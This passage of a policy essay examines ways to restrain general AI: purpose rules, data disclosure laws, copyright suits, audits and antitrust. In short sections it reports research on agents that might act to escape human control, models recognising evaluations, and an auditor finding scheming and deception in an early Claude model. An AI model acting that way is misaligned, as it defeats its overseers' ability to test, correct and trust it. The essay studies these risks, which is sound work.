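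A European purpose rule would only partly cover models trained abroad. The rule binds later users too, so a European company could not lawfully build on an American model that had no stated purpose, and the authorities could keep the model's developer out of the European market. But developers could still train and sell general models elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues note how easily models cross borders. Once a foreign developer published a model's weights, anyone in Europe could download them and run the model privately. A purpose rule in one country or bloc would change what companies openly sold there, but it would prevent AGI only if the other countries able to build it adopted the same rule.

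### Whether narrow systems can replace general ones

A ban on general models would be easier to accept if specialised ones could do the same work. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2025) argues in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* that systems such as AlphaFold and Waymo's self-driving software won't deceive or blackmail people, because they operate within much narrower limits. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end-to-end view of AI safety* suggests that narrow AI and small models may be easier to assure. The New Lines Institute (2026) says that today's general-purpose models are not reliable or understandable enough for safety-critical work. These are good reasons to prefer narrow systems where they work, but they don't show how much of general models' work narrow systems can do.

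AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot write up the results, is the best example in favour of specialised models. In a 2020 contest, its second version predicted many proteins' shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Biologists had a well-defined problem, a large public collection of solved examples and a clear way to score each prediction.

BloombergGPT is the usual counterexample. Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced the 50-billion-parameter model in 2023, having trained it on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year, Li and colleagues found in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* that GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tasks they compared, but not at identifying the names of people and companies. GPT-4 probably took around a hundred times as much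 compute to train, so the result shows that a much larger general model can beat a specialist, but not that a general model is better when both are trained with the same compute.

Mathematics and programming have since provided closer comparisons. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. In 2025 a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The problems differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the general model needed much less help.

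*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) makes a similar comparison on a single set of problems. OpenAI gave one model, o1-ioi, extra training in programming, along with hand-written strategies for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points under contest rules. A later model, o3, scored about 396 without those strategies, enough for a gold medal. Part of the difference came from a year of general progress. Such progress is also a problem for anyone selling specialised models, because the next general model may overtake them.

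Training a general model further in one field does not always improve its performance in that field. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024) compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. When the prompt included three worked examples before each question, the medical models were better in 12% of comparisons, worse in 38% and about equal in the rest.

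Very small specialist models can still beat general ones on narrowly defined puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a network with about 5 million parameters that solved 87% of a set of extremely hard sudoku puzzles, while the general language models in the comparison solved none. A similar network with about 7 million parameters scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, ahead of several much larger models. But by the end of 2025, the best general models had passed 50% on that test.

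These results suggest that a strict purpose rule would do little harm in fields like protein structure and eye disease, where the inputs and the right answers are well defined. It would do much more harm in office work, programming and open-ended research, where tasks vary and people describe them in ordinary language. Many products in those fields look specialised but run on a general model. A law strict enough to prevent AGI would force the makers of most of these products to withdraw them or rebuild them with worse results.

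### Agents that cannot be safely tested

In their 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen and colleagues draw the line at long-term planning instead of generality. They are concerned with agents that choose the plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. If developers trained such an agent to maximise a reward that people can withhold, a capable enough agent would have a reason to stop people from withholding it.

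Testing may not reveal whether such an agent would try to escape human control. If the test gives the agent a real chance to escape, the test is itself dangerous. If it doesn't, the agent's good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance, and the agent may recognise that it is being tested. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Since nobody could safely measure how capable the agents were, regulators would estimate their capability from the resources used to make them, including compute.

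There is some evidence that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. This supports one step of the argument but does not show that a model would use the knowledge to hide a plan.

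Cohen and colleagues' ban would cover different systems than a purpose rule would. An agent that manages a pension fund could pass even a strict purpose rule, because its purpose is narrow and a tester can measure its returns. The ban would forbid that agent if it planned far ahead and was capable enough, because it might pursue those returns in ways its owners could not stop. A chatbot that answered any question but made no long-term plans would fail the purpose rule, but the ban would not apply to it, at least until someone turned it into an agent.

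Khlaaf's account of safety helps explain the difference. She objects when AI developers treat a system as safe because it does what they intended, since the intended behaviour can itself do harm. A narrow purpose makes such harm easier to find but does not remove it. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that far exceed people in one dangerous field and are mediocre elsewhere. A model that designed viruses might have a precise purpose and pass every test of whether it worked. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's list of permitted purposes could exclude that model, but it would not exclude the pension fund's agent unless legislators also limited how the agent could pursue its purpose.

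## Data documentation and audits

Documentation and audit rules, which make up much of the ethics critics' list, mostly make developers reveal what they have built and what went into it, whereas a purpose rule limits what they may build. These rules could still restrain developers indirectly. If a published record showed that a company had trained its model on text it had no right to use, the text's owners could sue, and a court could make the company pay, get consent or delete the model. If auditors found a model dangerous, a regulator could forbid its release. Some of these steps have worked much better than others.

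### From datasheets to disclosure laws

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that data sets used to train AI come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components to describe how each part performs and what it is for. A data set's creators would state why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, whether the people described in it had consented, and which uses to avoid.

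Datasheets were voluntary and put no limit on the size of a dataset. Three years later, *Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru co-wrote, recommended that developers set a budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they could document within it. Taken literally, that would limit how large a model could get. Ten trillion tokens is about 10 billion web pages of 1,000 tokens each. Spending one minute on each page would take a person about 83,000 working years and, at $20 an hour, cost $3.3 billion.

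The laws that followed require much less. Developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) tells them to cover every stage of training, name the large public data sets they used and list the top 10% of web domains by volume of content supplied. They can give the amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". They don't have to reveal the mixture of sources or list individual works. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's guide, *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*.

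Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013, reproduced by FindLaw, has required developers of generative AI to publish twelve items of information, including the sources or owners of their data sets, whether the data sets contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Another item is how the data sets "further the intended purpose" of the system. OpenAI's whole response, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is a few paragraphs that cover all its systems and name no data set. For the item on purpose, OpenAI writes that the data help its systems "better understand human language and the world". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes Anthropic's first disclosure as similarly broad.

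AB 2013 has no penalties of its own and no exemption for trade secrets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. The state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law. xAI is challenging AB 2013 as compelled speech. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law during the case, saying that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

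### What developers have revealed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release, so nobody outside the company could have used it to object to the training. OpenAI chose the form's top range for every type of data: over 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video. It named one public data set, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which of the archive's dated versions it used. The form also asks for the most relevant domains, and OpenAI answered with kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources".

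Other developers have been no more specific. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the European summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer had said which websites it crawled or mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits. By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked one. AIAL gave Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave its best grades to smaller developers who train on open data, such as the French company Pleias.

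The Commission can fine a developer for a poor summary of its training data, but its AI Office will not check whether the developer used a particular work. The office would therefore probably not catch a company that left out a pirated library. Even so, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* calls the summaries the best chance, for now, to see what goes into the leading models. Website owners can at least use a summary to learn which crawler to block.

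Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that all the major developers train on more or less the same public data, so complete, honest summaries of that data would list nearly identical domains. If so, publishing the lists would reveal few secrets, and a ruling against one company's web data would threaten all of them.

Copyright owners would learn more if they could ask about their own works. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would let them sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer failed to give them a list of the materials it used. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged the state's lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data.

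So far, the most damaging evidence has come from journalism and lawsuits rather than documentation or audits. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner examined Books3, a data set that several developers had used, and identified many of the pirated books in it. More evidence came out in court, where plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Disclosure has therefore often resulted from lawsuits rather than prompted them.

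### The Anthropic settlement

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on their books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without consent. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books for a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that fair use did not cover this.

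In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement covering roughly 480,000 works, or about $3,000 a work. Damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 a work, so the company's theoretical exposure was about $72 billion. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not any model.

The payment was slightly more than Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue for that quarter. A year later its quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, according to a securities filing, and the same payment would have equaled about eight days of revenue. Anthropic had also announced a $13 billion investment three days before the settlement amount became public. A penalty that looked very large in 2025 would therefore do little to deter a similar company now.

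Anthropic had also started buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages, which Alsup found lawful. Developers can therefore get the same text for a few dollars a book by buying second-hand, and authors get nothing from those sales.

A law that required consent would cost developers more. Settling a piracy claim over books cost $3,000 a book, or 3 cents a token for a 75,000-word book of about 100,000 tokens. At that price, 10 trillion tokens would cost $300 billion, though most web pages would sell for far less. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) cites an estimate that paying the writers of training text even low wages would cost billions of dollars. The largest developers could afford billions, but universities and new companies could not.

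### Whether training needs consent

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the authors have since asked him to let them appeal, citing differing rulings.

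In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware had already rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a legal search tool. Ross's tool was narrow and competed directly with its source, while Alsup stressed how different a language model is from the books it is trained on. On that reasoning, fair use protects a general model better than a specialised one. On Chhabria's reasoning, it protects a general model less, because a model that can write any kind of book could flood the market for all of them.

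European courts also differ. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store the pictures. Getty Images, which brought the London case, had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any took place in Britain. A developer could likewise avoid a national consent rule by training abroad.

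Suing is slow even when the developers are all in one country. Writers including the journalist John Carreyrou tried to sue six companies together, and a California judge told them to bring six separate cases, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

### Orders to delete a model

Algorithmic disgorgement is an order to delete a model built from unlawfully obtained data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used it since 2019.

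| Company | Year | What it had to delete, besides data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Algorithms derived from Facebook users' data |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Face-recognition models trained on customers' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Algorithms built with data from young children who used its weight-loss app |
| Ring | 2023 | Models derived from customers' home videos that it had unlawfully reviewed |
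| Rite Aid | 2023 | Models and algorithms derived from its shops' face-recognition system |

These were specialised products, not general-purpose language models. The FTC did not publish the sizes of their models, but a face-recognition network of that period usually had tens of millions of parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Everalbum, WW, Ring and Rite Aid all settled, and Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt, so the orders are little evidence of what would happen if a rich company fought one in court. The *New York Times* sought a much larger deletion when it sued OpenAI in 2023, the destruction of GPT models that included its articles.

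If a court ordered OpenAI to delete Astra because 1% of its training text was unlawful, OpenAI could remove that text and train again on the other 99%. Retraining on the same chips would take some months and cost the company a lot of sales, but the second model would probably be about as capable as the first.

The order would also have to address models trained on the deleted model's outputs. OpenAI says in its summary that it made some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. An order to delete GPT-5.4 would not affect Astra unless it covered every model trained on GPT-5.4's outputs. With that scope, one unlawful data set could lead to the deletion of several generations of models, including ones that hundreds of millions of people use, so a judge might well prefer to award money.

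### Models trained only on permitted text

If legislators required consent, the effect would depend largely on whether silence counted as consent. An opt-out rule lets a developer use any page whose owner has not refused, while an opt-in rule requires a licence for everything not in the public domain.

An opt-out rule for websites would do developers very little harm. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without the pages of websites that refuse AI crawlers. Leaving those pages out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but it hurt them in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where the missing pages included those of major publishers.

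Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss project, has applied a strict version of this rule on a much larger scale. Its developers removed the pages of any website that had blocked even one of the AI crawlers on their list, including older copies of those pages (*Apertus*, 2025). They trained the larger of their first two models, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Xu, Turki and colleagues concede in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that fully open models like theirs still trail models whose developers publish the weights but not the data. The data rules may explain part of that gap, as may differences in money and experience.

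Kandpal and colleagues tested an opt-in rule. They gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, research papers, old books and computer code, and excluded anything whose licence forbids commercial use. They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

The model trained on a trillion tokens beat older models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong on academic knowledge and programming but weak on some tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on one of these tests because openly licensed text includes few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies or sports.

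Both models did worse on most tests than Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twenty times as much as the larger of the two training runs on openly licensed text. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of the amount of text and computation than about the effect of licences. But openly licensed text was scarce, since Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens.

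Later work has tried to get around the shortage. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combines permissively licensed text with AI-generated text and other material that its makers consider low-risk. It outperformed earlier permissively licensed data sets, and its lead grew with model size. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) tested it by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the MixtureVitae model scored 0.39, while a model trained on a well-filtered web data set scored 0.26, barely above guessing. On nine other tasks, the web model led by 0.64 to 0.59. The paper concludes that licensing alone does not predict how good a model will be.

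These experiments are far too small to show how an opt-in rule would affect the largest models, but a rough calculation helps. Eight terabytes of text is about 2 trillion tokens, at four bytes each. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that developers can use the same text about four times with little loss, which gives the equivalent of about 8 trillion tokens. At the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 400 billion parameters. The training run would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to outside estimates for GPT-4.

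The real limit could be lower, because developers would filter out much of the text, or higher, because they could buy licences and add other languages. *The German Commons* (2025), for example, offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. Either way, an opt-in rule would shrink general models without making them narrow. Kandpal and colleagues' small models already answer science questions and write code, and GPT-4 did much more.

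An opt-in rule would also favour companies that can get consent through their terms of service. OpenAI already trains on conversations with ChatGPT users who have not opted out. Google and Meta could ask billions of users to agree, which would strengthen the companies that the ethics critics most want to weaken.

### Synthetic data

Developers short of text could use a model to generate more. Kandpal and colleagues avoided AI-generated text because nobody had established whether a developer may freely license the outputs of a model trained on unlicensed work. A consent law would have to settle this question. If it allowed such outputs, a company could train one model on everything, have it rewrite what it had learned, and train a second model on the result. The second model would get most of its knowledge from unlicensed pages, even though its training data contained none of them.

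To prevent this, regulators would have to trace each synthetic text back to the data used to train the model that wrote it, much as Aguirre would count the compute behind it. The European summary is a start, since developers are asked to name the models that generated their synthetic data. For unreleased models, they are asked for a description instead, and OpenAI wrote only that it uses "specialized internal and third-party models".

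Even if all training data could be traced, a developer could still improve a model by automatically generating mathematics problems and programming tasks, letting the model attempt them, and rewarding the answers that a program finds correct. Nobody owns those problems, so no one's consent is needed. Apertus went through this kind of training, and Xu and colleagues report that letting the smaller model reason before answering raised its mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The method works best where a computer can check the answer. It can't teach a model facts missing from its training text, so a consent rule would probably limit a model's knowledge of the world more than its reasoning.

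### What auditors can see and what they check

An audit examines the system or the company, not just the data. AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) classifies audits by who conducts them. A company's own staff conduct first-party audits, contractors it hires conduct second-party audits, and outsiders with no contract conduct third-party audits. In 2016, ProPublica's journalists conducted a third-party audit of software that scored defendants' risk of reoffending.

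Independent auditors usually have the least access, because companies rarely give model weights or internal documents to people they have not hired. An auditor who can only send questions to a model sees just its answers. With the weights, an auditor can also retrain the model slightly to find out what it could do with its safeguards removed. Internal documents may show that staff knew of a problem and released the model anyway. Auditors hired by the company may get more access, but have a conflict of interest if they want to be hired again.

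Auditors also need a standard, but AI Now found no agreement on one. The EU's Digital Services Act makes large online platforms pay for audits of "systemic risks", but it left so much undefined that the accounting firm Deloitte proposed to apply its own methods. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first companies to audit algorithms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too varied and diffuse. A general model is at least as hard to audit.

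An audit also has to affect what the developer does. In 2025 Anthropic asked Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. The audit seems to have made the product safer, but Anthropic had chosen the auditor, had no legal duty to take its advice, and still released a highly capable general model.

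### New York City's hiring-tool law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of software that employers use to score or screen job applicants. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

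The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the software, though applicants might use the number in a discrimination suit under another law.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. An employer that gets a bad audit result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

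The city made little effort to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software rejected them, and it had received only two complaints in two years. The maximum fine for a first violation is $500.

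Frontier AI should be easier to police in one respect, because its developers are few and well known. But a regulator that struggles to check whether a company has posted a document will find it much harder to judge whether a model is safe.

### Audits that can stop a model

The New York City law makes employers publish audit findings. To stop a model, a law also has to define failure and forbid the developer to train or release a model that fails. Aircraft and medicines face rules like that, but the main laws on frontier AI mostly lack them.

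In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to have a yearly independent audit of whether they were following the law and their own safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models, but does not require them to hire outside evaluators.

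The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, goes a little further. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to let qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. Developers still set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can step in if it disagrees, but the evaluators cannot block anything.

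The effect of a blocking audit on general AI would depend on the standard it used. If developers had to show that a model was safe in every use, then by Khlaaf's argument no general model could pass, and the audit would amount to a ban. If developers only had to follow their own safety plans, they could pass by writing plans they knew they could meet. An intermediate standard, such as a test for help with biological weapons, would stop models that failed until their developers fixed the problem. Several bills from 2026 would make an audit a condition of a licence.

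Before training, there is no model to test, so an auditor can review only the plan, the data and the security of the site. After training, the auditor can examine the model, but the company already has the weights. To prevent an AGI instead of delaying its sale, an audit would have to block the training run based on the plan, or stop it partway if tests of the unfinished model were alarming.

### AI Now's criticism and the need for records

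The AI Now Institute made its strongest objection to audits in 2023, when both ethics critics and technology companies were recommending them. It argued that audits examine a system's technical performance but not the company's business model or power. Companies can treat the paperwork as a business expense, which large ones can most easily afford. Audits also place the burden of finding harm on researchers and affected communities, who have the least money. The institute's most serious concern was that audits were displacing firmer rules, because legislators who had required an audit could feel that they had dealt with the problem.

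The case for audits is that nobody can enforce a rule without evidence. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) welcomed audits as a flexible way to make AI more transparent while allowing innovation, though the "audit-washing" in its title refers to audits done for show. AI Now partly agreed, noting that the impact assessments companies write under the GDPR give regulators records they can use. It contrasted vague audits with narrow inspections, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the ranking algorithm used by the travel website Trivago. That inspection worked because the regulator was checking whether Trivago had broken an existing rule.

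The safety advocates' remedies need the same evidence. Enforcing a compute cap depends on accurate logs of training runs, and a victim suing over a rogue agent needs a record of what it did. With a duty to hand over such records, the incidents that California alleges in its suit against OpenAI might also have come to light sooner.

By April 2026, AI Now wanted both firm rules and audits. In its data centre toolkit, it calls for outright bans on particular uses and independent testing at every stage from data collection to deployment. It also asks states to give enforcement agencies the staff to oversee the testing. The toolkit does not specify what test result should stop a general model.

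## Antitrust

The AI Now Institute mainly objected that audits leave a company's power untouched. Antitrust law, which restricts monopolies, mergers and deals between competitors, addresses that power directly. It could hold back general AI if the labs depend on a few large technology companies for money and computing, and nobody else would supply these once regulators stopped those companies from doing so.

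### AI Now's case

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) traces newer AI labs' dependence on the technology giants to about 2012, when it became clear that more data and computation would improve existing algorithms. The giants already had both, and they were quick to hire the researchers. Newer labs had to rent computing from them and reach customers through their products. During the dispute over how to remedy Google's search monopoly, OpenAI offered to buy Google's browser, Chrome.

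In a chapter on AGI, the AI Now Institute adds that the promise of imminent AGI keeps investors paying for ever larger models. If that is right, cutting the labs off from the big tech companies would remove much of the money and computing power behind the largest training runs. But Brennan and colleagues aim more broadly to break up big companies, change how venture capital works and invest in public technology, so that smaller companies can grow slowly. An industry like that might not build AGI, or it might contain more companies trying to.

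### What the cloud companies get

The best official evidence is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It draws on confidential documents the FTC ordered the five companies to provide. The cloud companies received equity, a share of revenue and, in some cases, exclusive rights or a say in the labs' decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic got discounted computing but had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that the contracts could make it harder for labs to change cloud providers, and that cloud companies might favour their partners over other labs.

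The spending commitments make it cheaper for a cloud company to fund a lab. Suppose the company invests $10 billion, the lab spends $8 billion of that on the company's cloud, and the company spends $4 billion to supply the computing. The company has then paid a net $6 billion for a stake that would cost an outside investor $10 billion. Without these deals, labs would probably have to offer investors better terms.

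The study did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the study's significance under the Trump administration uncertain. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, wrote when the study came out that AI could drive innovation and economic growth (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). An official with that view is unlikely to use antitrust to scale back AI development.

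### Blocking mergers and partnerships

Regulators can block a merger before it happens, but a partnership often falls outside merger law. In May 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral, because the two were still distinct companies. A critique published by the AI Now Institute says the authority "simply threw in the towel". It adds that even a regulator that can review a partnership must still show harm under conventional tests, such as a large share of a well-defined market.

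Brennan and colleagues cite Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm, a chip designer, as an antitrust success. Arm stayed independent, listed its shares and beat earnings estimates. But Nvidia gave up the purchase in 2022 and still went on to supply most of the world's AI chips. The outcome preserved a competitor but did little to limit the supply of computing.

A ban on partnerships would have mattered more in 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI and few others would have put a billion dollars into a small research lab. It might have delayed GPT-4 by years. Today it would mostly affect new labs, which have less money and fewer customers than OpenAI.

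Many supporters of stricter merger review want AI development to go faster. Tennessee Attorney General Skrmetti and Frazier worry that large companies will buy up AI start-ups, as they did in social media. Blocking those purchases would keep more competitors in business.

### Separating cloud companies from labs

A stricter rule would forbid a company that sells cloud computing from owning an AI lab or a stake in one. Google would lose the most, because it owns DeepMind and designs its own AI chips. DeepMind would have to buy computing at market prices, which might shrink its largest training run. But Google's cloud business would no longer have a lab to favour, so it would rent the same chips to the highest bidder, probably another AGI developer.

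OpenAI's history suggests that a lab can get more computing when its ties to a tech giant loosen. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and within a week OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. A separation rule would make it easier for every lab to switch suppliers, so it would shrink training runs only if losing the giants' investment reduced labs' computing more than the wider choice of suppliers increased it.

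### Access to data and customers

Access remedies make a dominant company share something its rivals need. In the Google search case, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025. That September, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He barred exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine and Gemini chatbot, and ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors. He saw AI chatbots as a competitive threat to Google and wanted to stop the company from extending its search dominance to AI. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

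The ruling therefore helps other general-purpose chatbots compete. A European case goes further. Meta had changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots, while still letting businesses use AI for tasks such as customer service. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta it intended to order access for the excluded chatbots. Meta's rule favoured narrow systems over general ones, even if only to protect its own chatbot, and the Commission planned to use competition law to undo it.

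Similarly, if cloud companies had to offer every lab the same prices, smaller labs could train larger models. The biggest labs might lose their discounts, but the number of chips would not fall. A public computing centre could avoid helping labs build larger general models by admitting only narrow projects, but that would be a purpose rule rather than an antitrust rule.

### Breaking up firms

A break-up could divide a company's chips. If a court split the company into three equal parts, and each could use only its own chips, the largest training run would be a third of its former size. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, each part's runs would return to the original size in about eight months (ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years), or sooner if it could rent chips from the other two.

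Break-ups are also slow and hard to win. The government sued Google over search in October 2020 and got a remedy almost five years later. In that time, the largest known training run grew more than a thousandfold. *Artificial Power* counted the FTC's case against Meta among recent legal wins, but a judge ruled for Meta in November 2025.

The 1984 break-up of AT&T's Bell System is a discouraging precedent for using antitrust to slow innovation. Watzinger and Schnitzer, in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that American telecommunications patenting increased afterwards, mostly at companies outside the old monopoly. A court that broke up an AI company would hope for the same result, because antitrust law treats lower output as a harm.

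### Money from other investors

The labs can now raise more from other investors than they once got from the large cloud companies. According to the FTC, Microsoft's publicly reported investment in OpenAI was $13.75 billion by January 2025, and the reported investments in Anthropic were $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. Later that year SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion in a round led by investment firms, more than the $10.55 billion reported from Amazon and Google combined.

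xAI is the clearest counterexample to the claim that AGI projects need Microsoft, Amazon or Google. It built its own data centres with other investors' money and trained the record-sized Grok 4. It later became part of SpaceX, so it is still evidence that such runs need a very rich backer.

Brennan and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that AI had no profit-making uses and that the industry was a bubble. Anthropic's revenue has since reached $17 billion in a quarter, which weakens the first claim, though high revenue does not mean the company covers its costs. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, argues in *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* that big technology companies have not captured the market, because OpenAI leads among consumers and Anthropic appears to lead among businesses. That is a fair point about competition for customers, but both labs still rent computing from big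 technology companies, so antitrust could raise the labs' costs even if it couldn't cut off their funds.

### Whether more competitors means a faster race

Safety advocates have a reason to fear antitrust. Developers who expect a rival to reach AGI first may skip precautions that slow them down, and having more rivals may make this worse. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models this argument mathematically.

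In the model, each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The enmity between teams, *e*, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses

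*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, two teams take full precautions. Four teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and eight choose 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster.

The model assumes that precautions slow a team down, that one team wins everything, and that adding teams makes none of them weaker. Antitrust might make the last assumption false by spreading the same chips over more labs. Each lab would have fewer chips for a single run, although together they could run more experiments.

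Senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in an essay excerpted by Lockwood that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of autonomous AI. These statements are some direct evidence of the pressure because they come from people who know the labs well, though those people also have an interest in blaming competition for their employers' choices.

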